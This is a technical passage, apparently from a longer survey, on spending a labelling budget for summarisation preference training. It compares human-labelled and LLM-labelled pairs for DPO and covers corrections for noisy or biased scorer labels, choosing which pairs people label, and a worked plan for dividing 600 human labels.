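One objection to the faithfulness gains is that they rest mostly on automatic scores. No human raters checked Ye and colleagues' models, and AlignScore may miss some of the same errors as SummaC, one of the two metrics that had to agree on every label. The fairest human-labelled baseline, DPO, scored only about one point below its SFT starting point on AlignScore. When raters or LLM judges directly compared the overall quality of the two kinds of model, the automatic methods never clearly beat human labels, and models trained only for faithfulness usually lost. Banerjee and colleagues got better results from synthetic pairs, measured against the dataset's own summaries, but the posts and summary writers differed as well as the labels. The reward model trained on human labels predicted new human choices more accurately than the one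 trained on AI labels, by 79% to 74%. This higher accuracy did not lead to better final summaries, and elsewhere in the same study the less accurate of two reward models produced the better summariser.

Better instructions could also correct much of the bias in human labels. Hosking and colleagues suggest trained and well-paid annotators, precise definitions of each error, and several opinions per text. Most of the evidence against human labels comes from single, overall verdicts, many of them by crowd workers, so it is weak evidence about a clinician who checks a discharge summary for wrong doses. Lee and colleagues report some of the best results for AI labels, but still recommend carefully trained human experts as the standard in medicine and law.

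## What a fixed budget buys

A human-labelled pair costs many times as much as an automatically labelled one, so a team with a fixed budget has to choose between a few human pairs and many synthetic ones. Banerjee and colleagues spent the same amount on each source and compared the resulting models.

### The experiment

The human-labelled pairs came from the OpenAI TL;DR comparisons, with one pair per post. For the synthetic pairs, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote both the posts and the summaries. The prompt for each post described a person and asked for a Reddit-style post that this person might write. The model then summarised each post twice, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, compared the two summaries 32 times in random order. The summary with more votes became the chosen one. About 109,600 pairs remained after filtering.

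The team trained Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, all base models with no prior training to follow instructions. They ran SFT on the chosen summaries and then DPO on the pairs, with two passes over the data in each stage. The budgets were $100, $200, $300, $400 and $1,000 for each data source, with an additional run at $13,000 for human data only. The team trained every model twice, on different samples of the data.

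Each trained model summarised 2,048 test posts. An LLM judge, gpt-oss-20b, compared every summary with the one that human labellers had preferred in the TL;DR data. A win rate of 0.5 therefore means that the model's summaries are about as good as the preferred ones.

### Where the prices come from

Banerjee and colleagues put the price of a human-labelled pair at $1.30, an estimate based on a different task. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, paid crowd workers at least $60,000 to provoke a chatbot into harmful replies. Dividing that sum by the number of conversations gives $1.30 to $1.55, depending on the count used. Most of these conversations had one to four turns, and at each turn the worker wrote a message and picked the more harmful of two replies, whereas someone labelling a summary pair reads one Reddit post and two short summaries.

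Other estimates are lower. Lee and colleagues estimated $0.67 for a TL;DR pair by multiplying the average length of 304 words by a commercial labelling service's rate. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports $0.10 to $0.70 per pair for trained annotators, who took between ten seconds and five minutes on each.

The synthetic price is easier to check because it can be calculated from token counts and published rates. Writing all the posts and summaries, including those the team later discarded, cost $12.64. Judging them cost $2,111.78, or 99.4% of the total. The total came to $0.0194 per pair, so $1,000 buys about 51,500 synthetic pairs or 769 human ones.

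The number of votes determines almost all of this cost. From the same token counts, fewer votes would give these prices:

| Votes per pair | Cost per pair | Pairs for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | $0.0194 | 51,500 |
| 8 | $0.0049 | 203,000 |
| 2 | $0.0013 | 758,000 |
| 1 | $0.0007 | 1.4 million |

The extra votes change few labels. On average, 88.1% of the votes on a pair of summaries matched the majority, so a single vote would usually have produced the same label. A majority of three would have done so at most 96% of the time. Matching the majority also doesn't make a label right. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, a labeller that reasoned once with the summaries in each order agreed with people on 78.0% of pairs. Sampling 16 lines of reasoning and averaging the results lowered agreement to between 72.8% and 76.2%.

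Two votes, one in each order, are therefore a sensible starting point, and a team can collect more where the two disagree. If it collects 32 votes instead, it should use the vote share as a score and drop pairs with narrow majorities, which has much the same effect as a minimum score gap. Banerjee and colleagues dropped only exact ties, which were under 1% of pairs.

Neither price includes training or engineers' time. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of DPO on an eight-billion-parameter model at about $0.0003 per example, or $3 for 10,000 pairs. This is negligible next to the cost of human labels, but it would add almost a quarter to the cost of pairs labelled with two votes. At these budgets, engineers' time could easily cost more than the synthetic data.

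### What the money bought

Most of the improvement from synthetic pairs came within the first $100, which buys about 5,150 pairs. After that, win rates levelled off or fell slightly. With human pairs, Olmo and Llama stayed close to their starting win rates of nearly zero at every budget up to $1,000. At $13,000, which buys 10,000 human pairs, both models improved sharply but stayed below their best results with synthetic pairs. Llama's win rate reached 0.59 with human pairs and 0.72 with synthetic ones.

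The models started from nearly zero, so their gains overstate how much they learned about summarising. Untrained models wrote 469 tokens on average, and the judge was instructed that a summary should lose if it repeated passages, showed its planning or was longer than the post. Much of the early gain probably came from learning to write something short and stop.

Qwen could already summarise, with a win rate of 0.41 before training, and small amounts of human data made it worse:

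| Human pairs | Cost | Qwen's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 0.41 |
| 76 | $100 | 0.33 |
| 153 | $200 | 0.23 |
| 230 | $300 | 0.20 |
| 307 | $400 | 0.21 |
| 769 | $1,000 | 0.28 |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 0.31 |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 0.42 |
| 8,000 | $10,400 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 0.52 |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 0.53 |

Qwen needed about 6,000 human-labelled pairs to recover its original performance. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that training on a small dataset damages a skill the model already has, and that improving the skill takes more data. A team starting from a capable model should therefore always include the original model in its comparison, since training on a few hundred dollars' worth of human labels can make the model worse.

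Human data did better on the study's other task, giving helpful answers in conversation. The best human source was HelpSteer3, in which annotators followed explicit guidelines to compare assistants' replies. At a budget of $13,000, it overtook the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. The $1.30 price is probably too low for HelpSteer3, because its examples average 1,052 tokens, compared with 356 for TL;DR, and take longer to read.

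Training on preferences inferred from Reddit votes, another human source, left all three models less helpful than before. Limiting the data to question-and-answer forums and to pairs with a clear difference in votes did not solve the problem. Human data can evidently be much better or much worse than synthetic data, depending on how people made the judgements and what they compared.

### Splitting the money between both sources

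Banerjee and colleagues also divided $13,000 between the two sources. Because the prices differ so much, a small share of the money buys a large share of the pairs. If a share α of the budget goes to human data and c is the price of a pair, the ratio of synthetic to human pairs is

$$\frac{n_{\text{synthetic}}}{n_{\text{human}}} = \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{c_{\text{human}}}{c_{\text{synthetic}}}$$

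For summaries, a human pair costs about 67 times as much as a synthetic one. Even with 95% of the money spent on human data, the remaining 5% buys 3.5 synthetic pairs for each human pair. The team therefore tested only splits that gave human data between 95% and 99% of the budget.

On both tasks, almost every mixture of human and synthetic data did worse on average than the better of the two sources alone. Llama's win rate on summaries was between 0.52 and 0.56 at every split, compared with 0.59 from human data alone and 0.72 from synthetic data alone.

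Output length suggests one reason. Models trained on mixtures wrote summaries averaging 37 tokens, compared with 92 for models trained only on synthetic data. The posters' own summaries in the TL;DR data have between 24 and 48 tokens. The test posts are real Reddit posts, like those in the human pairs, so a model trained on both sources may have learned to summarise real posts in the human style and invented ones in the synthetic style. Testing this would require synthetic summaries of real posts.

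Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by adding AI labels to the human-labelled comparisons, so both kinds of label covered the same posts and summaries. The combination didn't help either, with a win rate over SFT of 71% against 74% for human labels alone, a difference that was not significant. Both experiments pooled all the data, so neither shows whether saving human labels for selected cases or a later stage would help.

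### Unfinished sentences as a warning sign

More synthetic data sometimes made models worse. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 0.876 to 0.794 at the $1,000 budget, and Llama's win rate on summaries declined steadily between $300 and $1,000. A larger budget also means more training steps. The $1,000 budget bought 51,500 pairs, more than twice the roughly 23,000 at which many models peaked in the earlier TL;DR experiments on excessive training. The decline may therefore come from overtraining as well as repetitive data.

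Banerjee and colleagues found that the share of responses that end mid-sentence is an easily measured sign of this decline. The share rose from 5.5% to 17.5% as Olmo got worse, and from 1.6% to 8.1% for Llama's summaries. Whenever the win rate changed by more than one point between budgets, the share of unfinished responses moved in the opposite direction.

The check needs only a fixed set of documents and a simple program, so a team can run it on every checkpoint. A sharp rise in the rate is a good reason to run a full evaluation. A flat rate is weak evidence that quality has held up, because the rate may change little even when quality falls. The check also works badly for models trained on the human TL;DR summaries, which often lack a final full stop.

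### Price is not the main reason synthetic data won

For summaries, synthetic data beat human labels with equal numbers of pairs as well as at equal cost, so quantity alone doesn't explain its advantage. About $200 buys 10,000 synthetic pairs, the same number as the human pairs in the $13,000 tier. With that many pairs, the synthetic-trained models had already made most of their gains.

A lower price for human pairs would not change this result. Banerjee and colleagues varied it only between $1.00 and $1.60 per pair, but even at $0.10, the bottom of the *Skywork-Reward-V2* range, the 10,000 human pairs would cost $1,000 and still produce a worse summariser than a few hundred dollars' worth of synthetic pairs. The explanation must be in the data or the evaluation.

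The age of the summaries is a likely cause. More than half of the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues used to train their final reward model involve only the posters' own summaries and the output of two early SFT models, with 0.75 and 1.3 billion parameters. The synthetic pairs contain summaries by a much newer model with eight billion parameters. SFT trains each model to imitate the chosen summaries in its own dataset, so the models trained on synthetic pairs had better examples to copy before DPO began.

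This matters even more because the test compares each model with the preferred TL;DR summaries, so a model that imitated them perfectly would win about half the time. Qwen's recovery on human data ended at 0.53, close to that level. The eight-billion-parameter generator might easily beat the same references without any preference training. Its win rate on the test posts is the most important missing baseline, because if it were about 0.7, imitating the generator could be enough to explain Llama's 0.72. Results after SFT but before DPO would also help show how much the preferences contributed.

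Lee and colleagues' result supports this explanation, since human and AI labels on the same old summaries produced about equally good summarisers. The advantage in Banerjee and colleagues' experiment therefore probably comes more from who wrote the summaries than from who labelled them. HelpSteer3's success also supports this, since it contains recent assistant replies.

The small human budgets are also a poor test because, with 76 pairs and a batch size of 16, each training stage makes only about ten updates to the model. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) found that SFT alone works best with fewer than 1,000 annotated examples, which covers every human budget up to $1,000. With more data, spending most of the budget on preferences gave better results. On summarisation, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for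 SFT. Wang and colleagues found that a wide range of splits usually comes within 10% of the best result, so the exact split matters less than this suggests. Banerjee and colleagues used every pair in both stages, so they had no split to choose.

### How far to trust the judge

Language models labelled the synthetic pairs and also evaluated the trained models, which could bias the results towards synthetic data. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that LLM judges favour models trained on data from language models related to the judge, especially when the trained models are small. Banerjee and colleagues reduced this risk by using models from three different developers as generator, labeller and evaluator.

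The similarity of the instructions is a bigger concern. The labeller and the evaluator got nearly the same opening question, and both had to consider coverage, accuracy and coherence while giving little or no weight to the poster's tone. The human TL;DR labellers, however, were told to consider whether a summary matched the post's purpose and style. The synthetic-trained models therefore learned from labels based on much the same criteria as the test. Their summaries averaged 92 tokens, compared with 213 for the human-trained models, so longer output does not explain their success.

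The judge is also less reliable on summaries than on conversations. The table shows how often each pair of evaluators agreed, with kappa in brackets. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Evaluators | Summaries | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 60% (0.21) | 80% (0.58) |
| Judge and first person | 78% (0.56) | 72% (0.43) |
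| Judge and second person | 66% (0.30) | 76% (0.50) |
| Judge and a newer LLM judge | 66% (0.30) | 84% (0.44) |

The human figures come from only 50 comparisons per task. The two LLM judges compared 2,048 summaries from each of five models, so their low agreement is not due to sampling noise. Random disagreement would mostly pull win rates towards 0.5 and hide real differences, but systematic disagreement could change which model wins, and the agreement rates alone cannot rule that out. A few hundred blind human comparisons between the best synthetic-trained and human-trained versions of Llama would show which is better far more reliably than more LLM judgments.

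### Budgeting for repeated rounds

Banerjee and colleagues ran one round with summaries from a separate generator, so they did not test the repeated loop, but their prices can help in planning one. Suppose a team has 10,000 posts of 500 tokens each. For each post, its model writes nine short summaries, and Qwen3-32B scores each summary with two prompts and a one-number answer. At the same rates, this would cost about $0.004 per post, or $40 per round, so three rounds with fresh candidates would cost about $120.

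Each round would need new human labels, because on-policy pairs go out of date as the model changes. At $0.67 each, 10,000 labels per round for three rounds would cost about $20,000, and training would stop while people worked. The cost difference grows with longer sources. At Lee and colleagues' rate, a human comparison for a 7,500-word document would cost at least $16.50, while generating and scoring nine summaries would cost about six cents.

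However, the loop is unlikely to repeat the large gains from the first $100, because those models learned from summaries by a different and more capable writer. In the loop, the model learns from its own summaries, so nearly all the benefit has to come from the scorer's choices. A team whose model summarises badly could first fine-tune it on a stronger model's summaries, then start the loop.

The plateau may also come later in the loop, because each round's summaries come from an improved model. In Banerjee and colleagues' experiment, every additional pair came from the same generator, and they suspect that each batch added less new information than the last. Better summaries are also harder to rank, so at some point a better scorer will help more than additional pairs. At $40 per round, a team can afford a larger judge or a claim-by-claim check.

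It may be better to spend more of the budget on later rounds. In *Spend Wisely*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) studied a loop in which a model generates data, keeps samples that score well and trains on them. They proved that if every round uses the same amount of data, random error in the updates can keep the model a fixed distance from the best result, however many rounds it runs. Using more data in each successive round removes this limit, because errors from early rounds fade while those from the last rounds remain. Increasing the amount also worked better than keeping it constant in their experiments on image denoising and mathematical reasoning.

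If spending doubles each round, a team with $300 for three rounds would spend about $43, $86 and $171. Yang and colleagues did not test DPO or summaries, and their theory covers random scoring errors, not consistent bias. A biased scorer would do the most damage in the largest round, so the team should retest the scorer on the model's latest summaries before spending the final $171.

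## Using human labels where they add most

A team that trains on tens of thousands of synthetic pairs can often afford a few hundred human labels as well. Those labels help most with the scorer's consistent mistakes, which the team needs people to find. It can compensate for random mistakes without human labels.

### What a wrong label does to training

DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks differently from the label, so one wrong label can cancel several right ones. Suppose the model correctly prefers one summary to another with a margin of 2. A correct label on this pair gets a weight of σ(−2), or 0.12. A wrong label gets σ(2), or 0.88, which is about seven times as much, and its gradient points in the opposite direction.

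*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) shows that the opposing pushes from right and wrong labels balance at a margin that depends on the share of right labels. If a share $q$ of the labels on similar pairs is right, the ideal margin is $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, which also follows from Chen, Yang and colleagues' formula for conflicting judgements. This margin is 2.2 when 90% of the labels are right, 0.85 when 70% are right and zero when half are right. Random errors spread evenly over the data shrink every margin, but the model still prefers the better summary.

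Systematic errors fall mostly on one kind of pair. If the scorer picks the longer summary in 70% of the pairs where the shorter one is better, $q$ is 0.3 for those pairs and the ideal margin is −0.85. The model learns to prefer the worse summary, and more data brings it closer to that target. Overall accuracy can hide the problem. If these pairs make up 15% of the data and the scorer is right on 95% of the others, it is still right about 85% of the time.

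More data helps against random label errors, but the number of pairs needed rises steeply with the error rate. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) proves that if a share $\varepsilon$ of labels is flipped at random, the bound on the model's shortfall grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 1.7 for 20% flips, 2.5 for 30% and 5 for 40%. If the shortfall falls with the square root of the number of pairs, as is usual, making up for 30% flips takes about six times as many pairs, and making up for 40% takes 25 times as many. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), plain DPO's accuracy in ranking pairs fell from 63.6% to 55.2% as random flips rose from none to 40%.

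Human labels contain errors too. *RLTHF* trained a reward model on all the human labels in TL;DR and in a dialogue dataset, then used it to flip labels that seemed wrong. On both datasets, DPO improved the model more with the revised set of labels than with the original.

### Handling random errors without people

If a team knows the flip rate, it can correct the loss directly. The robust loss in *Provably Robust DPO* combines the DPO loss for the label as given with the loss for the reversed label:

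$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{given}} - \varepsilon\,L_{\text{reversed}}}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over random flips, this equals the loss with correct labels.

Another approach gives less weight to pairs whose labels look wrong. The simplest version multiplies each pair's loss by σ(margin), the model's estimate of the probability that the label is right. In the example above, this cuts the wrong label's weight from 0.88 to 0.10, the same as the right label's new weight, so one wrong label now cancels only one right label.

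Qu and colleagues instead trained a small network to set the weights, which takes the sum and difference of the two summaries' implied rewards as inputs. To train it without clean labels, they translated each post into Chinese and back, and favoured weights that kept the model's confident preferences the same for both versions. They tested this on TL;DR with Llama-2-7B and randomly flipped labels. GPT-5.1 compared each method's summaries of 800 posts with plain DPO's. The table shows each method's win percentage minus its loss percentage.

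| Method | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softened labels (cDPO) | −21.9 | −24.4 | −14.8 |
| Robust loss (rDPO) | +32.9 | +41.4 | +41.1 |
| More weight on low-loss pairs (Dr. DPO) | +44.4 | +51.8 | +36.5 |
| Fixed weight, σ(margin) | +44.3 | +53.0 | +36.5 |
| Learned weights | +47.6 | +52.6 | +49.5 |
| Learned weights, using some clean labels | +41.4 | +52.4 | +52.9 |

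Each figure has a standard error of about 2.6 points. At 20% and 30% flips, the fixed weight did about as well as the learned weights, and it takes only one extra line of code. The network justified its extra complexity only at 40%. Clean labels added little, so collecting them for this purpose is a poor use of human effort.

All these flips were random. If a scorer consistently favours long summaries, the model soon learns to favour them too, and correct labels that contradict this bias then get lower weights. Translating the post doesn't expose the bias, because the summaries stay the same length.

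### When preference training fails to help

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, studied systematic errors. A small language model wrote the demonstrations for SFT, and a classifier built on the same small model labelled the preference pairs. They then trained a larger model on both. The tasks were school maths, database queries and following instructions safely, with models of 2 to 70 billion parameters.

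SFT worked fairly well, and the larger models became more accurate than the small models that had taught them. Several rounds of DPO then added little or nothing, and sometimes made the model worse. On the maths task, DPO improved the model when a perfect judge labelled the same kind of pairs, so the labels were a large part of the problem.

With perfect labels, DPO worked best with a low $\beta$, which let the model change a lot. With unreliable labels, a low $\beta$ made the model worse. Only a high $\beta$ helped, but it also kept the model too close to its starting point to unlearn the errors from SFT. Filtering the labels helped somewhat. After one round on the maths task, accuracy was 32% with all the labels and 36% with only the 15% the classifier was most confident about.

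The team's alternative uses comparisons to repair the demonstrations:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and fine-tune one model on each.
2. Have each model write new answers to the questions in the other half.
3. Ask the annotator to compare each new answer with the existing one.
4. Replace up to 15% of the demonstrations, starting with the cases in which the annotator was most confident.
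5. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on the updated demonstrations, and repeat.

This method beat DPO in all four combinations of task and model size. Replacing demonstrations without the comparisons made the model worse. The researchers then repeated the experiment with people who had only one to two minutes to write an answer and up to a minute to compare two. One worker had explained "random forest", a machine learning method, as an unmapped forest, and another worker replaced this with the model's correct explanation. Again, repairing the demonstrations improved the model faster than DPO, which levelled off.

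None of these tasks was summarisation, and DPO on metric labels has improved many summarisers, so the failure isn't inevitable. It is most likely when both the demonstrations and the scorer are poor. A team in that position could usefully ask people whether the model's summary of a document is better than the reference summary, and replace the reference if it is. This would probably remove many of the faulty references in news datasets.

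### Subtracting the scorer's bias

A small human-labelled set can also correct the synthetic labels during training. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, call their method debiased DPO:

1. Have the scorer label a large set of pairs, and calculate the average DPO loss on them.
2. Have people label a small set of pairs, and have the scorer label the same pairs.
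3. On the small set, calculate the DPO loss twice, once with the scorer's labels and once with the human ones.
4. Subtract the average difference between the two from the loss on the large set.

$$L_{\text{debiased}} = L_{\text{scorer}}^{\text{large}} - \big(L_{\text{scorer}}^{\text{small}} - L_{\text{human}}^{\text{small}}\big)$$

When the scorer and the person agree, the two losses on the small set cancel. When they disagree, the losses differ by exactly the DPO margin, so the correction pushes the model towards the person's choice with constant strength. The ordinary DPO push weakens as the model learns to prefer that choice, but this one does not, which is a reason to keep training short.

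Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, derive a similar loss for image generators. When 500 of 10,000 pairs have human labels, each disagreement between a human and the scorer moves their training target 20 times as far as replacing the scorer's label would. Pooling human and scorer labels gives each human label the weight of one pair, which leaves the scorer's bias almost unchanged.

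The method relies on several assumptions:

- The human labels define the target. Random slips average out, but if people consistently overlook confident errors, the model learns to make them.
- The human-labelled pairs resemble the others. If they came from a different model, the team has to reweight them by how likely the current model was to write each summary. Drawing them at random from the model's own pairs avoids this.
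- The scorer has not trained on the same human labels. If it has, it will agree with them too often and the correction will shrink towards zero.

In the theory, the error from the human-labelled set grows with $\sqrt{\nu/n}$, where $n$ is the number of human labels and $\nu$ is the rate at which the scorer disagrees with them. Halving the disagreement rate therefore reduces this error as much as doubling the number of human labels.

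Xia and colleagues tested the method on TL;DR with a small Qwen judge that they had altered to favour longer summaries. They used Claude Haiku 5.5 in place of human labellers, and the judge agreed with it on 63% of pairs. The table shows win rates against the dataset's reference summaries, judged by Haiku and by a GPT model not used in training.

| Share of trusted labels | Pooled DPO, Haiku | Debiased DPO, Haiku | Pooled DPO, GPT | Debiased DPO, GPT |
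|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67.1 | 69.5 | 69.5 | 69.9 |
| 10% | 67.9 | 73.4 | 70.3 | 72.5 |
| 20% | 71.8 | 74.6 | 71.9 | 74.1 |
| 30% | 72.5 | 76.3 | 72.9 | 74.8 |
| 100% | 81.6 | – | 77.2 | – |

The pool had 14,764 posts, so 5% is about 740 trusted labels. With that many, the gain under the outside judge was 0.4 points, well within the margin of error of 1.2. With about 1,480 labels, the gain was 2.2 points. These results come from single training runs. A model trained on the trusted labels alone might have done nearly as well, but the main comparisons don't include one. The team similarly corrected IPO, a method related to DPO. This raised the win rate under Haiku from 65.6% to 69.8%, but there was no improvement under the GPT judge.

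On images, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues used a quarter of the human labels and came close to the results of fully human-labelled training. Their gains were largest where the synthetic labels differed most from human ones.

### Which pairs people should label

If people can label only some of the pairs, the obvious ones to choose are those the model is least certain about. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) tested this for chat in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*. Their model wrote eight answers to each prompt, giving 28 possible pairs, and they used its implied rewards to choose which pair to label. Choosing the pair with the smallest difference in implied reward gave better models than choosing at random, and choosing the pair with the largest difference gave worse ones. Over three rounds, training on small-difference pairs kept improving the model, while random pairs eventually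 made it worse.

They also varied how many labels they used in each round. Using most of the labels in the first round gave a win rate of 13.5%, as judged by GPT-4, compared with 12.1% for using most in the last. The standard error is about 1.2 points, so this is weak evidence against the advice to use more data in later rounds.

A reward model did all the labelling in this experiment, whereas human labellers get tired and contradict themselves on close pairs. Gooding and Mansoor's reward model learned very little from the pairs on which labellers agreed least, and *RLTHF* reports that errors in human labels are mixed in with the hard pairs its method sends to people. *Random Is Hard to Beat* also found no consistent benefit from choosing uncertain pairs.

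For summaries, it may be better to have people label pairs on which two scorers confidently disagree. The agreement filter discards these pairs, but a person can often settle them by checking one claim against the source. Labelling them also shows where a scorer is consistently wrong. These pairs aren't a random sample, so a team that wants to use them for bias correction has to record how it chose them. If people label one in ten of the disputed pairs and one in fifty of the rest, each label on a disputed pair should count ten times and every other label fifty times.

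### Clicks as a human signal

A service with many users can collect human preferences without hiring anyone. For *Leveraging Generative Models for Real-Time Query-Driven Text Summarization*, Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2025) collected such preferences at the Chinese search company Baidu. Their model has 0.1 billion parameters and extracts the part of a web page that answers a user's query, in about 80 tokens.

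For popular combinations of query and page, the team generated several summaries with different decoding methods and showed users two alternatives in the same position on the results page. They kept a pair for DPO only if clicks clearly and consistently favoured one summary. Popularity matters because each click provides little information. If 10% of viewers click one summary and 11% click the other, reliably detecting the difference takes about 15,000 views of each.

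The model was trained first on 14 million summaries by a 10-billion-parameter model, then on 6,160 written by humans. DPO on the click pairs raised its ROUGE-2 score (two-word overlap with annotators' summaries) from 45.9 to 51.3. This is good evidence that the clicks carried information, because the annotators' summaries played no part in choosing the pairs. Professional raters preferred the finished model to Baidu's existing system by a net 21 percentage points and rated it on par with the 10-billion-parameter model. They did not compare versions with and without DPO, so ROUGE is the only measure of what the clicks added.

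In live use, the new system's click-through rate rose by 0.8%, but a model trained on clicks should get more of them. Click-through rate can also mislead, because users have no reason to click when a summary fully answers their question and may click when it is vague. Baidu's summaries reuse the page's own wording, which limits the harm. A team whose model writes in its own words should check click-trained summaries for faithfulness and missing answers.

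### Writing criteria instead of labels

People can also contribute by stating what makes an answer good. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, start from a written criterion, such as "cite primary sources", and build pairs around it. Their method is called CAPS:

1. A language model writes prompts for which the criterion might matter.
2. Several models write 20 answers to each prompt.
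3. A judge scores each answer from 1 to 10 on the criterion. The same judge, without seeing the criterion, scores overall quality.
4. The team keeps a prompt only if answers that meet the criterion also score higher on overall quality, by 0.5 to 2 standard deviations.
5. For each possible pair, the team divides the gap on the criterion by the larger of the two gaps, and drops pairs below 0.6.

If two summaries differ by 4 points on the criterion and 2 points overall, the pair scores 1 and is kept. If they differ by 2 points on the criterion and 5 overall, the pair scores 0.4 and is discarded, because most of the overall difference must come from something other than the criterion.

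The team trained Qwen3-8B on 20,000 of these pairs and compared it with the same model trained on 35,000 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3.

| Benchmark | Before DPO | 35,000 human pairs | 20,000 CAPS pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.3 | 84.5 | 86.3 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 25.7 | 32.3 | 35.0 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 57.0 | 66.5 | 68.6 |
| Creative Writing | 59.0 | 59.0 | 74.5 |

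Outside creative writing, the lead over human labels is two to three points, from a single training run. The synthetic pairs also depend heavily on human judgement, because their criteria came from HelpSteer3. In a closer comparison using criteria from 5,000 HelpSteer3 pairs, training on 3,000 CAPS pairs matched training on the original 5,000.

Choosing pairs carefully improved results. The model reached 29.7 on IFBench when trained on random pairs of the same answers, and 31.0 or 31.7 when the pairs were chosen by a single kind of score. On Chinese legal questions, where the criteria came from statutes and nobody labelled preferences, CAPS raised the model's score from 41.3 to 47.9, while training on random pairs lowered it to 33.4.

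The method isn't always cheap. For medicine, producing 2,000 pairs took 5.4 million judge calls and cost an estimated $1,600 to $1,900. That is 80 to 95 cents a pair, more than Lee and colleagues' estimate for a human label on TL;DR.

The approach of Wang, Lu and colleagues suits fields with explicit standards, though they did not test it on summaries. A clinician could write the rule "give the dose with every drug" once, instead of applying it to hundreds of pairs without stating it.

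### Dividing 600 labels

Suppose a team plans two rounds of training and can pay for 600 human comparisons. At $0.67 each, these cost about $400. This is one reasonable division:

| Use | Labels |
|---|---|
| Measuring and correcting the scorer's length bias | 150 |
| Testing the corrected scorer before round 1 | 100 |
| Testing it again before round 2, on the new model's summaries | 100 |
| Comparing the final model with the original | 250 |

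For the first 150 human labels, the team draws random pairs of the model's own summaries. Suppose the scorer picks the longer summary in 66% of these pairs and people pick it in 54%. If the scorer and people disagree on 30% of pairs, the 12-point difference has a standard error of about 4.4 points, so the scorer's bias toward longer summaries is probably real. The team then subtracts a length penalty from every score and increases the penalty until the scorer picks the longer summary in 54% of all candidate pairs. 150 labels are enough for this because it adjusts only one number. Full debiased DPO used 740 labels and gained almost nothing according to the outside judge.

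The next 100 labels have to be new, since the corrected scorer was fitted to the first 150. The scorer's agreement with them can be compared with figures from Stiennon and colleagues' data. On pairs from one of their supervised models, two labellers agreed 71% of the time, and a reward model trained on human labels agreed with a labeller 70% of the time. Always choosing the longer summary matched the labeller 57% of the time, as did always choosing the one with the higher ROUGE score. A scorer that reaches 70% on 100 pairs is nearly three standard errors above 57%. One that reaches 60% may be measuring little more than length, and the team should replace it before training.

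The 250 final comparisons use documents not used in the earlier steps. Even if a quarter are ties, about 190 remain, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 60%.

An LLM judge can make these 250 labels go further. The idea is the same as in debiased DPO, and statisticians call it prediction-powered inference. The judge compares 5,000 pairs, including the 250 that people labelled, and the team calculates

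$$\text{win rate} = \text{people} + \lambda\,\big(\text{judge on all pairs} - \text{judge on the 250}\big)$$

If people prefer the new model on 58% of 250 pairs, and the judge prefers it on 64% of those pairs and 68% of all 5,000, then with $\lambda$ at 0.5 the estimated win rate is 58% + 0.5 × (68% − 64%) = 60%. When the judge agrees with people on 75% of pairs and win rates are near 50%, 0.5 is the best setting, and the estimate is as precise as one from about 330 human labels alone. With $\lambda$ at 1, the judge's disagreements with people would add as much noise as its extra comparisons remove.

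If money for another 1,500 labels turns up, debiased DPO becomes worth trying, with the pairs drawn at random from the current model's summaries.
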